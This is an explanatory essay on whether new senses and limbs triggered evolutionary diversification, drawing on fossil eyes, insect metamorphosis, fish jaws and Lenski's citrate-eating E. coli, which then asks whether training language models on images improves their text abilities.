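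Sighted animals' share of all genera peaked early, then settled at a fairly low and stable level after the Ordovician, the period that followed the Cambrian. The genera therefore do not show a lasting expansion of sighted animals. Aberhan and colleagues suggest that the pressure to develop eyes rose in the Cambrian and that behavioural constraints balanced it afterwards. Presumably an animal that sits in one place and filters food from the water gains little from seeing well.

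The result changes within groups that contain both sighted and blind genera. Sighted genera diversified more strongly in trilobites, gastropods (snails and their relatives), echinoderms (starfish, sea urchins and their relatives) and bivalves living on the sea floor. The same was true in pectinoids (scallops and their relatives), but these overlap with the other bivalves, so they are not really a separate test.

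These two results can easily both be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. In a hypothetical sea of 100 genera, 40 are sighted snails, 10 are blind snails, and 50 are shellfish that never had eyes. Over the next 50 million years, the sighted snails double to 80 genera, the blind snails stay at 10, and the shellfish increase to 110 for reasons unrelated to vision.

| | Start | 50 million years later |
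|---|---|---|
| Sighted snails | 40 | 80 |
| Blind snails | 10 | 10 |
| Eyeless shellfish | 50 | 110 |
| Sighted share of all genera | 40% | 40% |

Among snails, the number of sighted genera doubled while the number of blind genera stayed the same. The total doesn't show this difference, because the overall share of sighted genera also depends on everything else that makes one group grow faster than another. That share can fall even when eyes are an advantage. Most trilobites could see, for example, so many sighted genera disappeared as trilobites declined and died out.

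The comparison within groups is better for studying the effect of vision, since a sighted snail and a blind snail have much more in common than a snail and an oyster. But the overall share is a more direct measure of whether a new sense comes to dominate, and by that measure vision has not done so over the last 440 million years.

Sighted genera did better mainly because blind genera died out faster. Suppose both kinds produce new genera at a rate of 0.10 per existing genus per million years, but sighted genera go extinct at a rate of 0.07 and blind ones at 0.09. Their net growth rates are then 0.03 and 0.01. Starting from 10 genera each, after 50 million years there would be about 45 sighted genera and 16 blind ones, even though neither kind had a burst of innovation. Eyes may therefore promote diversification without setting off a rapid expansion.

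At least some of the evidence also concerns the loss of sight. Fleming and colleagues infer that the ancestor of all trilobites could probably see in colour, so blind trilobites most likely descended from sighted ones. A lineage that loses its eyes may already be adapting to a narrow way of life, which could by itself make extinction more likely. The comparison of trilobites is therefore better evidence about the risks of losing eyes than about what happened when animals first gained them.

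### Did the first animals with eyes hold back the rest?

Alan de Queiroz raised another possibility in *Do image-forming eyes promote evolutionary diversification?* (1999) and *Contingent predictability in evolution* (2002). Groups that had eyes first may have slowed the diversification of groups that acquired them later. By the time a second or third lineage could see, sighted competitors and predators may already have taken up the ways of life that sight makes possible.

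If so, the same organ could have a large effect the first time it evolved and a small one afterwards. A sister-clade comparison, which gives every pair equal weight, would then understate the effect of eyes on the first groups to have them. The suggestion would also fit the early peak in the share of sighted genera that Aberhan and colleagues later found. But biologists could use it to explain away almost any negative result by saying that the group arrived too late. A proper test would have to show that the benefit shrinks with each later arrival, which would be difficult because image-forming eyes have so few independent origins, with such uncertain dates.

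### Eyes and limbs across the animal phyla

A different approach is to compare eyes with other traits. Jezkova and Wiens (2017), in *What explains patterns of diversification and richness among animal phyla?*, tested 18 traits to see which ones best predicted the diversification rates of the animal phyla, allowing for how the phyla are related. The best combination had five traits and explained about 74% of the variation in rates:

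- a skeleton
- parasitism
- living outside the sea
- eyes or other light-detecting organs
- separate sexes

A model with only the first three explained about 67%, so eyes and separate sexes together added about seven percentage points. Once biologists know whether the animals in a phylum have a skeleton, live as parasites or have left the sea, learning that they have eyes improves the prediction very little. Eyes may still be important, because the effects of traits that tend to occur together are hard to separate, and some of the variation attributed to skeletons may be due to eyes.

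Jezkova and Wiens list limbs among the traits with surprisingly little effect on diversification, along with heads and complex digestive and circulatory systems. This is the most direct result available on new ways of acting. It could arise because some groups with legs, such as arthropods, have an enormous number of species, while others, such as velvet worms and tardigrades, have comparatively few.

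The percentages need to be read with some caution. The best-fitting combination of traits probably fits partly by chance, because 18 traits can form more than 262,000 combinations and biologists recognise only about 34 animal phyla. The trait "eyes or other light-detecting organs" also includes simple light-sensitive spots, but Parker's theory is only about eyes that form images.

Comparing phyla may also exaggerate the importance of diversification rates in general. Yu and Wiens (2024), in *The causes of species richness patterns among clades*, point out that groups of the same rank tend to be similar in age, so age can explain little of the difference in their species numbers. When they picked groups of animals at random from a very large evolutionary tree, the number of species in a group depended most strongly on its age and only weakly on its diversification rate.

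Parker's article claims that more than 95% of multicelled animals have eyes. If that figure refers to species, most of it reflects the success of one phylum, the arthropods, which make up about 80% of described animal species, according to Yu and Wiens. Arthropods also have a hard skeleton, jointed legs and, in the insects, wings, so eyes may not be the main reason for their success.

### Wings and metamorphosis

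Insects were the first animals to fly, and they make up more than half of all described species, so wings look like an obvious cause of their diversity. James Rainford and colleagues tested this in their 2014 paper, *Phylogenetic Distribution of Extant Richness Suggests Metamorphosis Is a Key Innovation Driving Diversification in Insects*. They built a dated tree of the families of insects and their closest six-legged relatives, added the number of living species in each family, and looked for places where the diversification rate had changed.

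The most prominent increase coincided with complete metamorphosis, not with wings. In complete metamorphosis, a larva turns into a pupa and then into a very different adult, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Beetles, flies, wasps and moths all develop this way. Dragonflies and cockroaches have wings but no pupal stage, and their groups contain far fewer species.

Metamorphosis is a change in how an animal grows, not a new sense or limb. One common explanation for its success is that larvae and adults can eat different food and don't compete with each other. But wings could still have been necessary, because the insects that evolved complete metamorphosis already had them, and flight may be part of why a separate adult stage is so useful. Each trait also appears to have evolved only once in insects. The study is therefore decent evidence that wings alone did not bring the biggest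 acceleration, and weaker evidence that metamorphosis caused it.

### A second set of jaws

The throat jaws of wrasses and parrotfish are an example of a new way of acting. Like many bony fish, they have two sets of jaws, one in the mouth to catch food and one in the throat to process it. Their throat jaws are unusually powerful. The two halves of the lower jaw have joined into one, a sling of muscle connects it to the skull, and the upper jaws move against the skull on a joint. Biologists have long thought that this freed the mouth to specialise, since it no longer had to crush food as well as catch it. In parrotfish, the throat jaws later evolved into a mill that grinds algae and coral.

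The family now has about 600 species, which eat nearly everything a fish can eat. In *Does evolutionary innovation in pharyngeal jaws lead to rapid lineage diversification*, Alfaro, Brock and colleagues (2009) asked whether the jaws explain why there are so many species. They built a dated tree of 131 species to check whether the family branched rapidly soon after the jaws appeared and then slowed as the fish filled the available niches, as expected after a key innovation.

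They found no early burst of new species. The family's living members share an ancestor from about 57 million years ago, and early branching seems to have kept a roughly constant pace. The family's background diversification rate was 0.086 per million years, barely above the average of 0.081 for the larger group of fish it belongs to. Two accelerations stood out, both much later. One occurred about 30 million years after the throat jaws evolved, in a branch of the wrasses that contains more than 40% of the family's species outside the parrotfish. The other was in two young genera of parrotfish, *Scarus* and *Chlorurus*.

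The grinding mill's apparent effect on the formation of new species came entirely from two of the many genera that have it, *Scarus* and *Chlorurus*. Alfaro and colleagues first found that lineages with the mill formed new species about four times as fast as those without it. When they removed the two genera and ran the test again, the rates were 0.053 and 0.057, practically the same. Both tests used BiSSE, a method that Rabosky and Goldberg later showed to be prone to false alarms.

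Alfaro and colleagues think sexual selection is a better explanation for those two genera, in which males and females have strikingly different colours. A model based on colour did fit the data better than one based on the mill. But their case for colour is much weaker than their case against the mill, because they defined the colour trait so that it covered exactly the parrotfish in the fast-growing branch, which almost guaranteed a good fit.

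High extinction could have erased an early burst from a tree of living species, and the fossil record of these fish is too poor to check. Alfaro and colleagues doubt that this happened, because other marine fish of similar age still show such bursts. Cichlids, a family of mostly freshwater fish, evolved similar throat jaws independently and show a similar pattern. Most of the 1,800 or so species in their largest East African group arose within the last 2.4 million years, well after the jaws did. The jaws may have increased the variety of feeding equipment more than the number of species. They would then be a key innovation under the ecological definition but not under the one based on rates.

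### A sample chosen for its successes

Biologists chose to study eyes, wings and throat jaws largely because they belong to groups with many species, so the sample favours the idea that new organs set off bursts of new species. Even so, the tests found only one fairly repeatable advantage, the better survival of sighted genera, and no clear case of a burst that began when a new sense or limb appeared. A sample that included obscure groups would probably give the idea less support. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, gives flamingos and anteaters as examples of animals with striking new features but very few species. He also notes that throat jaws accompany rapid diversification in some groups of fish but not in others, and that some diversifications happened without any recognisable novelty.

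New ways of life and new species are less closely linked than the argument from evolution needs. *Limited role of functional differentiation in early diversification of animals* (Knope et al., 2015) compared the number of marine animal types with the number of basic ways in which they lived, such as how they moved and fed. Body plans diversified early, but ways of life diversified late. Growth in the number of types did not depend on growth in the ways of life, so groups could become very diverse while their members kept living in much the same way.

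Biologists who knew only that a lineage had just gained a new sense or limb could reasonably expect some of its descendants to do things their ancestors could not, but they would have little reason to expect a burst of new species. To predict a burst, they would also need to know what other traits the animals had, which competitors were already there, and whether the new ability was an advantage in that environment.

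## Why do some new traits have no large effect for millions of years?

Grasses now cover much of the Earth's land, but for most of their history they were minor plants. Vandana Prasad, Caroline Strömberg and colleagues reported in 2005 that they had found traces of grasses in fossilised dinosaur dung, which means grasses are at least 66 million years old. Wagner (2017) writes in *The White-Knight Hypothesis, or Does the Environment Limit Innovations?* that even 30 million years ago they had little ecological importance. They became a dominant family only after more than 40 million years, when the drier climate of the Miocene (which began about 23 million years ago) let grasslands spread.

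Palaeontologists call such a delay a macroevolutionary lag. Douglas Erwin, who studies the early history of animals, calls the origin of a new trait a novelty. He calls its later success, when it changes how organisms live together, an innovation. In his terms, grasses were a novelty in the age of the dinosaurs and became an innovation in the Miocene.

The delay was even longer for lucinid clams, which house bacteria that make food with the help of sulphur compounds. Wagner dates the clams' origin to more than 400 million years ago and their success to the late Cretaceous, after mangroves and seagrasses had created sulphur-rich mud for them to live in. He puts the delay at 200 million years, but his dates imply more than 300 million.

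Wagner distinguishes two reasons for a delay. A population may lack the mutation it needs to use what is already around it, or it may already have a trait that is useless until the environment changes. Grasses and lucinids seem to fit the second explanation, but biologists can't test this by rerunning the Miocene without the drought. They can run roughly similar experiments with bacteria.

### Twelve flasks and an unused food

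In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in six or seven generations. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes samples that it can later revive.

The bacteria live on glucose, which runs out each day. The liquid also contains citrate, about twelve molecules for each one of glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces the large dose to a 1950 recipe, which used that much citrate because it helped penicillin kill bacteria. Later laboratories copied the recipe unchanged.

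The cells can digest citrate once it is inside them. They have a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries it in, but the gene is off when oxygen is present.

In January 2003, one flask turned much cloudier than the others. The researchers suspected contamination, ended the population, and restarted the line from the sample frozen at generation 33,000 (Blount, 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*). Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. Tests showed that the bacteria were *E. coli* from the same line and were growing on citrate.

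Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, sequenced 29 strains from different dates and divided the change into three stages:

1. Potentiation: earlier mutations produced bacteria in which citrate use could evolve. Blount and colleagues infer at least two of them, one shared by three lineages that had separated by generation 20,000, and one found only in the lineage that later ate citrate.
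2. Actualisation: by generation 31,500, a copying error had duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters. This put one copy of *citT* next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.
3. Refinement: over the next 1,500 generations, further mutations made the new ability effective. By about generation 33,000 the citrate-eaters had taken over, and the population had grown several-fold.

The second stage produced the new trait, but it had almost no effect. When Blount and colleagues put the switched-on gene into a strain that could not use citrate, the cells needed more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate. In Lenski's experiment, they would have been in a new flask long before then. Leon and colleagues found that the duplication gave the earliest known citrate-eater an advantage of only 2.2%.

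Biologists disagree about which refinement mattered most. Blount and colleagues credited extra copies of the switched-on gene, *citT*, because a strain they gave many copies grew about as well as one from generation 33,000. Leon and colleagues emphasise a mutation that activates another gene, *dctA*. The *citT* protein imports citrate only by exporting a smaller molecule such as succinate, and *dctA* lets the cell take the succinate back. Blount and colleagues had doubted that the mutation was important, because another strain from generation 33,000 lacked it and grew better on citrate.

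### Replaying the frozen samples

One extremely rare mutation that needed no preparation might explain the whole delay. If so, samples from any date should be about equally likely to produce citrate-eaters. Blount tested this by reviving old samples and letting them evolve again. He found no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations.

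In total, the replays used 270 strains, 13 of which produced 17 citrate-eating mutants between them. All 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. In the lineage that first produced citrate-eaters, 8 of the 37 strains tested produced them again, compared with only 4 of 152 in the two other lineages alive at the time. A population's history clearly affected its chances of evolving the trait, though even the bacteria most likely to evolve it rarely did.

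Leon and colleagues later inserted a switched-on *citT* into strains from different dates and had each compete with an otherwise identical strain that lacked it. They found that this history was not a steady build-up.

| Strains along the line that led to citrate use | Effect of the switched-on gene on fitness |
|---|---|
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7%, barely detectable |
| Generations 10,000–20,000 | −5.4% |
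| Generations 25,000–27,000 | +0.4%, no clear effect |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% |

So the first step towards citrate was probably slightly useful on the first day of the experiment. But many other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more, and bacteria with those mutations would have driven any early citrate-eaters extinct. The population then adapted to glucose in a way that made importing citrate harmful, until later mutations removed the harm. By then the easy improvements on glucose had run out, so an advantage of 2.4% was among the best available.

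At least some of the preparation had nothing to do with citrate, so tracking only progress on citrate would have missed it. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, 2015) traces part of the preparation to a gene called *gltA*. Leon and colleagues note that removing an early *gltA* mutation from the first known citrate-eater makes its new ability highly harmful. That mutation improves growth on acetate, a waste product that *E. coli* releases when it grows on glucose. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation in a long-term evolution experiment with Escherichia coli* likewise credits adaptation to acetate with making the ability slightly useful instead of harmful.

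*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) rejects this account. When Minnich and Hovde gave a different strain of *E. coli* only citrate to eat, it evolved the ability to use citrate within 12 to 100 generations. When they followed Lenski's procedure but moved the bacteria weekly instead of daily, citrate-eaters appeared in one or two weeks. They conclude that citrate use does not depend on rare earlier mutations. Leon and colleagues answer that starvation makes even a weak ability to use citrate an advantage, which hides any effect of the bacteria's evolutionary history.

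The critics have shown that the trait is not inherently hard to evolve, and that a different routine can cut the wait from 15 years to weeks. But a result under starvation can't explain why late samples did better than early ones under Lenski's own conditions. Minnich and Hovde also point out that Lenski's strain needed an extra mutation because its gene for sensing succinate is broken, while theirs is intact. This explains part of the delay well, but it is also an effect of history, only an older one. Wagner uses the citrate-eaters as an example of innovation that had to wait for a mutation, but it seems more accurate to say that they waited for one because of their environment.

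### Several conditions at once

In 2015, Michael Donoghue and Michael Sanderson, who study plant evolution, made a similar case for whole groups of species. They argued that radiations, in which one group branches into many species, usually follow a combination of traits, environmental changes and movements to new places. These accumulate one after another along the branches of the evolutionary tree, in a sequence they call a confluence. Their main example is the bromeliads, the family that includes the pineapple.

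In *Perfect storms shape biodiversity in time and space*, Jablonski and Edie (2023) share Chipman's doubt that any single factor could have caused the Cambrian explosion. Bivalves, such as clams and mussels, appeared in the Cambrian but did not diversify greatly for tens of millions of years. Jablonski and Edie infer that the traits bivalves started with were not enough to make them diversify. Insects had nearly their full range of mouthparts before flowering plants diversified, so the mouthparts can't simply be a response to flowers.

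Their account also explains why most groups never become very large. Suppose a radiation needs four conditions, one of which is a new sense, and each of the other three is present in one lineage in five, independently of the rest. Then only one in 125 lineages that gain the sense (5 × 5 × 5) will meet all four conditions. A radiation starts when the last condition arrives, so if each is equally likely to be last, the new sense will come just before only a quarter of radiations.

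This approach can explain too much. Jablonski and Edie's list for flowering plants includes duplicated genomes, short life cycles, partnerships with fungi and animals, and changes in climate. With that many candidates, some combination will fit almost any history. Jablonski and Edie recommend comparing the giant groups with their less diverse relatives to see which factors the relatives lacked. Until biologists do this systematically, the case for combinations rests more on the failure of single causes to explain the pattern than on direct tests.

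### Eyes before legs, feathers before flight

If new traits depend on one another, a new sense may be of little use until an animal can act on it. The move of vertebrates onto land may be an example. According to *From water to land*, vertebrates saw underwater for more than 150 million years before they began to look above the surface, about 390 million years ago. Because water absorbs and scatters light, they could see for metres at most underwater, but for kilometres in air.

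MacIver, Schmitz and colleagues (2017) found in *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates* that the average eye socket in the ancestors of land vertebrates grew from 13 to 36 millimetres over about 12 million years. The eyes also moved to the top of the head, and both changes came long before fins became limbs. MacIver and colleagues think the animals hunted like crocodiles, with their eyes just above the water, and that seeing prey on the shore then favoured individuals that could reach it, at first only for short trips. The prey was already there, since insects had colonised the land some 50 million years earlier (*A short natural history of mental time travels*).

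Larger eyes would barely have helped the animals see farther underwater, so life below the surface does not explain the growth well. Northwestern University's *Vision, not limbs, led fish onto land 385 million years ago* (2017) adds that one group later returned to the water for good, and its eyes shrank back to the usual size for fish. This makes the link between large eyes and seeing in air fairly convincing. The claim that vision led to limbs is weaker because it relies mostly on the order of events. Limbs could also have been useful for moving through shallow, weedy water.

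The traits birds use to fly evolved in a different order. Early meat-eating dinosaurs already had hollow bones and a wishbone. Later relatives such as *Caudipteryx* had vaned feathers on arms far too short for flying. In 2013 Amy Balanoff and colleagues reported that some dinosaurs that were not birds had larger brains for their size than *Archaeopteryx*, an early bird from about 150 million years ago. Much of the brainpower for seeing and steering in the air may therefore have evolved before flight. The deep, bony keel that anchors the flight muscles of most modern birds evolved later, and *Archaeopteryx* did not have one.

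But birds also provide some of the best evidence for a burst. In 2014 Stephen Brusatte and colleagues measured how quickly the anatomy of dinosaurs and early birds had changed. They found no large gap between the first birds and their closest relatives. The bird body evolved gradually over tens of millions of years, but once it was complete, it began to change unusually fast. This burst was in anatomy, not in the number of species.

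### Is a delayed burst still a jump?

A long wait followed by rapid growth can still be a jump, as it was for the citrate-eating bacteria in Lenski's flasks. Before the citrate-eaters evolved, the bacteria had reached lower peak densities than their ancestor, so the trend in population size was flat or falling. The several-fold rise in population size that followed was far above that trend.

The original argument was meant to predict the date of a jump from the arrival of a new sense or limb. Under this reply, the jump still happens, but later. Someone who saw the first citrate-eaters at generation 31,500 and expected immediate growth would have been about 1,500 generations too early. If the same mutation had appeared at generation 15,000, natural selection would probably have removed it. Leon and colleagues report that the other 11 populations had not evolved the ability to eat citrate after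 more than 60,000 generations.

Allowing for delays also makes the argument harder to test. If the delay can be any length, the throat jaws of wrasses could explain an acceleration that came 30 million years later, but so could almost any other trait the fish acquired in the meantime. To make a delayed jump a testable prediction, a forecaster has to name the missing condition before it arrives.

The size of the citrate jump could have been roughly predicted, but not its timing. Citrate and glucose both have six carbon atoms per molecule, so anyone who read the recipe for the growth medium could have worked out that the unused citrate held about twelve times as much carbon as the glucose. That puts a rough limit on how much the population could grow, but the actual growth also depends on how well the cells use citrate once they have access to it. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia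 coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment* followed citrate-eaters for another 2,500 generations and found rapid improvement, but also many dying cells and some populations whose fitness seemed to have declined.

The timing was harder to predict, though some warning was possible. By generation 29,000, a weak ability to use citrate would already have been more valuable than a typical successful mutation. A biologist who ran Leon and colleagues' test then would have learned that conditions were right about 2,500 generations before the trait appeared. But they would have needed to know which gene to switch on and to build a crude version of the trait before it evolved. Even then, they could not have used the test to predict when the trait would appear, because citrate-eaters rarely appeared in the replays, including those that started from well-prepared bacteria.

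## Does learning to see make a language model more capable at anything else?

Although biologists can't observe how many species a group of lizards would have had without sticky toes, AI researchers can observe how a language model performs without sight. They can train the same model twice, once with pictures and once without, and compare the two on tasks that contain no pictures. If the model trained with pictures scores higher, the difference is spillover. In the experiments so far, spillover is small on general tests and somewhat larger on questions about spatial relationships.

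### How pictures get into a language model

A language model doesn't work on words directly. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Anything that arrives as lists of the same length can go in alongside the text. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a common design with three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. A picture passes through them roughly as follows:

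1. Software cuts the picture into small square patches. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, a picture of 1,280 by 960 pixels gives 1,200 patches.
2. The vision encoder, a network that has already learned from images, turns the patches into lists of numbers that describe what they show.
3. The projector, a much smaller network, converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for its tokens.
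4. The language model receives these visual tokens in the same sequence as the words of the question and predicts its answer one token at a time, as usual.

The parts then train together on pictures and text until the visual tokens help the model predict the accompanying words. In many designs the model never has to predict the picture itself, so a picture affects training only as far as it helps the model predict nearby words.

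Some models work without a separate image encoder, passing raw image patches through a single simple layer and training the language model to do the rest of the visual processing. Mustafa Shukor and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) that models without a separate encoder did better than models with one at small sizes and about equally well at larger sizes.

Developers can add sight to a finished text model or train on text and pictures from the start, which they call native training. Adding it later is cheaper because it reuses a working text model. Kimi Team compared different starting times while keeping the total amounts of text and visual data fixed. One model trained on 10% visual tokens throughout. Another trained on text alone for the first 80% of its training, then on an even mixture of text and visual tokens. The first model scored 43.8 on visual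 reasoning and the second 39.0. The second also scored slightly lower on text knowledge, at 43.1 compared with 45.5.

But adding vision late need not damage a model's language ability. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes a text model with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that was trained on a trillion tokens of text before the researchers added vision. They tried several ways of adding the pictures while continuing training on a mixture that was 70% text. With every method, the model's average text score stayed within a point of the score of a control model that had continued training on text alone.

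### GPT-4's exams with and without vision

OpenAI tested GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, both with and without vision. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 34 exams and coding tests. The two versions got identical results on 25 of them, and the version with vision did better on seven and worse on two.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without vision | GPT-4 with vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 213 | 298 | 298 |
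| SAT reading and writing | 670 | 710 | 710 |
| GRE Verbal | 154 | 165 | 169 |
| GRE Quantitative | 147 | 157 | 163 |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 30 | 48 | 60 |
| AMC 10 (for younger pupils) | 36 | 36 | 30 |

Not all of these differences are spillover, because the version with vision could also see the diagrams in the exam papers, which probably helped in mathematics. Text-only exams are a better test, and on those the scores with vision were either the same (the bar exam) or slightly higher (GRE Verbal). The AMC differences look large only because a correct answer earns six points. The version with vision gained the equivalent of two questions on one paper and lost the equivalent of one on the other. On most exams, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without vision raised scores far more than adding vision did.

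The early version of GPT-4 with vision did worse than the text version on general language tests, according to Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)*. On one exam, it also did worse with pictures than with captions describing them. *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023) reports three attempts by GPT-4 Turbo with Vision at the mathematics section of Brazil's 2023 exam. It scored 54.55% without the pictures, 65.91% with them and 75.00% when captions replaced them. Those percentages match 24, 29 and 33 correct answers out of 44. Captions may make the questions easier, because a good caption already picks out what matters. On the 2022 exam, pictures and captions gave the same score.

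### Real pictures against blank ones

A cleaner experiment has to hold everything but the pictures constant. This is hard because if researchers remove captioned photographs from the training data, they also remove the text in the captions.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, solved this by keeping the captions and blanking out the pictures. They trained pairs of models from scratch at six sizes, on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of pictures with accompanying text. One model in each pair received the real image patches, while the other received the same number of meaningless filler tokens in the same places. Each model in the largest pair used 3 billion parameters at a time.

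The two versions learned ordinary text about equally well. Their losses on text, which measure how badly a model predicts the next token, never differed by more than about 0.13% within a pair. On 15 general language tests, the largest model averaged 46.3% with real pictures and 45.8% with blank ones. Results on individual tests were mixed. With real pictures, the model did better at writing code but worse on a set of logic problems, scoring 40.8% against 45.0%.

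The clearest difference was in spatial reasoning. Wu and colleagues gave the models 15 tests with questions about a scene, a route or a stack of blocks described only in words. The model that had trained on real pictures scored 44.3%, and the other scored 39.9%.

The 4.4-point gap probably overstates the benefit of real pictures. Wu and colleagues tested both models at 13 stages of training, and by their figures the gap averaged about 1.9 points. The model with blank pictures was very slightly ahead at three stages. Much of the late rise came from one test of recognising shapes from coordinates, on which the model with real pictures went from 42% to 71% between the last two stages. Wu and colleagues also trained each version only once, so luck could account for part of the difference. The lead was steadier in three kinds of task, averaging about 3 points in finding objects in a described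 scene and in following a route, and 5 points in planning how to stack blocks.

The block-stacking test also shows how a jump caused mostly by model size could be mistaken for an effect of sight. Building a tower of 5 to 12 blocks takes a long plan with no illegal moves. Among the models that saw real pictures, the four smallest never succeeded, the second largest succeeded in 0.8% of attempts, and the largest in 16.6%. The largest model with blank pictures succeeded in 13.0% of attempts, so most of the improvement came from size.

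### Learning science from pictures of pages

The best evidence for a broader benefit comes from training models on scientific papers. Developers normally extract the text from a PDF before a language model trains on it, and the extraction can garble equations, tables and diagrams. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made two copies of each of four existing models and gave both copies extra training on the same collection of papers. One copy learned from the extracted text. The other learned from images of the pages, by predicting what the next patch of the image would contain. Both copies then went through identical final training and took text-only tests.

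The copy that learned from page images did better in all 16 comparisons (four models on four tests), by between 0.4 and 4.8 points. It also needed only about 20 billion visual tokens, while the other copy read about 80 billion text tokens. The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, are typical:

| Model | No extra papers | Papers as extracted text | Papers as page images |
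|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 77.8% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 75.1% | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 27.5% | 30.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.7% | 43.9% | 47.1% |

Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 are pure language models, so even models with no visual training benefited. This is spillover, and it reached some of the strongest open models of the time. But a picture of a page contains its words as well as its figures, so the models may have learned more science because they had a more faithful copy of the papers, not because seeing made them better at reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that page images and extracted text performed about equally on material that was mostly plain text, and that the advantage of images grew with the amount of figures, equations and tables. Extracted text was also a weak baseline for the two Qwen models, because it slightly lowered their GPQA scores.

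Kimi Team report gains of a similar size from a different kind of training. They gave their model problems that require looking at a picture, such as counting objects or reading charts, and rewarded correct answers. Afterwards, its score rose from 84.3% to 86.4% on text-only GPQA Diamond and from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. This comparison doesn't include a matched model that got the same amount of practice on text problems, so some of the gain could come from more practice at solving problems.

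### The trouble with captions

Some experiments have found that visual training makes models worse at language. Much of the damage seems to come from the captions. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained models from scratch on text plus various kinds of visual data. Adding silent, uncaptioned video gave slightly better predictions on ordinary web text than training on text alone, while adding captioned images gave the worst predictions of any mixture. Captions are short and formulaic, and the more a set of captions differed from normal web writing, the worse the predictions became. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone.

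*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports a similar problem when training data is scarce. Models trained with pictures led briefly, and then the text-only models overtook them. To find out why, the researchers trained another model on the text from the picture data, without the pictures. It scored 70.56, while a model of the same design trained on the original text scored 75.21, so changing the text alone lowered the score by almost five points.

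Older comparisons are hard to interpret because a model that learns to see is usually also trained on different text, so its language scores can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to seeing.

### Does sight bend the curve?

The differences so far are between finished models. A change of pace would affect how quickly models improve as developers make them bigger. Researchers study this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, training data or training compute.

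Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues extended these laws to mixtures of modalities in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023). They ran more than 250 experiments with seven modalities, including text, images, speech and code, on models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. For a model that trains on two modalities, *i* and *j*, their law has this form:

L(i, j) = [L(i) + L(j)] ÷ 2 − C + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

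L(i) and L(j) are the losses of models trained on one modality each, N is the number of parameters, and D is the total amount of data. C is synergy, or how much the modalities help each other. The last two terms measure competition, which occurs because the modalities share a limited model and limited training. Competition shrinks as the model and the data grow, but synergy stays the same.

In a made-up example that ignores the data term, synergy lowers the loss by 0.10. Competition raises it by 0.16 at 1 billion parameters, and that increase halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

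| Parameters | Synergy | Competition | Net effect of mixing on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −0.10 | +0.16 | +0.06 (worse) |
| 10 billion | −0.10 | +0.08 | −0.02 (better) |
| 100 billion | −0.10 | +0.04 | −0.06 (better) |

Mixing modalities starts to help at just under 5 billion parameters. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) calls this crossing point the "competition barrier". Nothing sudden happens there, because competition falls at the same rate before and after it. The law also limits the total benefit to C, however large the model becomes. If the law is right, mixing modalities brings a gradual, one-off improvement and no lasting change in the rate of improvement. The gain can still be worth having. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested their law with a 30-billion-parameter model of speech and text, which clearly beat models trained on either one alone.

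Shukor and colleagues then directly measured the rate of improvement in models that trained on images and text from the start. Their loss scaled as compute to the power −0.049, compared with −0.048 for GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by about 10.7% with images and 10.5% without. The two figures come from different data, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that learning to see makes models improve faster.

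The 2023 formula averages the two modalities, so it can't show which one helps the other. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) replaces it with a formula that has separate terms for each direction. Language seems to help vision more than vision helps language. Tong and colleagues found that adding text made their models much better at generating images, while adding images barely changed their language ability.

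Pictures also have a price in compute. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, estimated how much more compute a mixed model needs to match the text loss of a text-only model:

| Picture data added, as a share of text data | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 16.9% |

Adding picture data harms the model's text performance less than the amount of added data would suggest, so the picture data must teach the model something about ordinary text. This help probably came from the words that accompany the pictures, because in a later experiment by the same team, which used the 30% mixture, the text loss was the same whether the pictures were real or blank.

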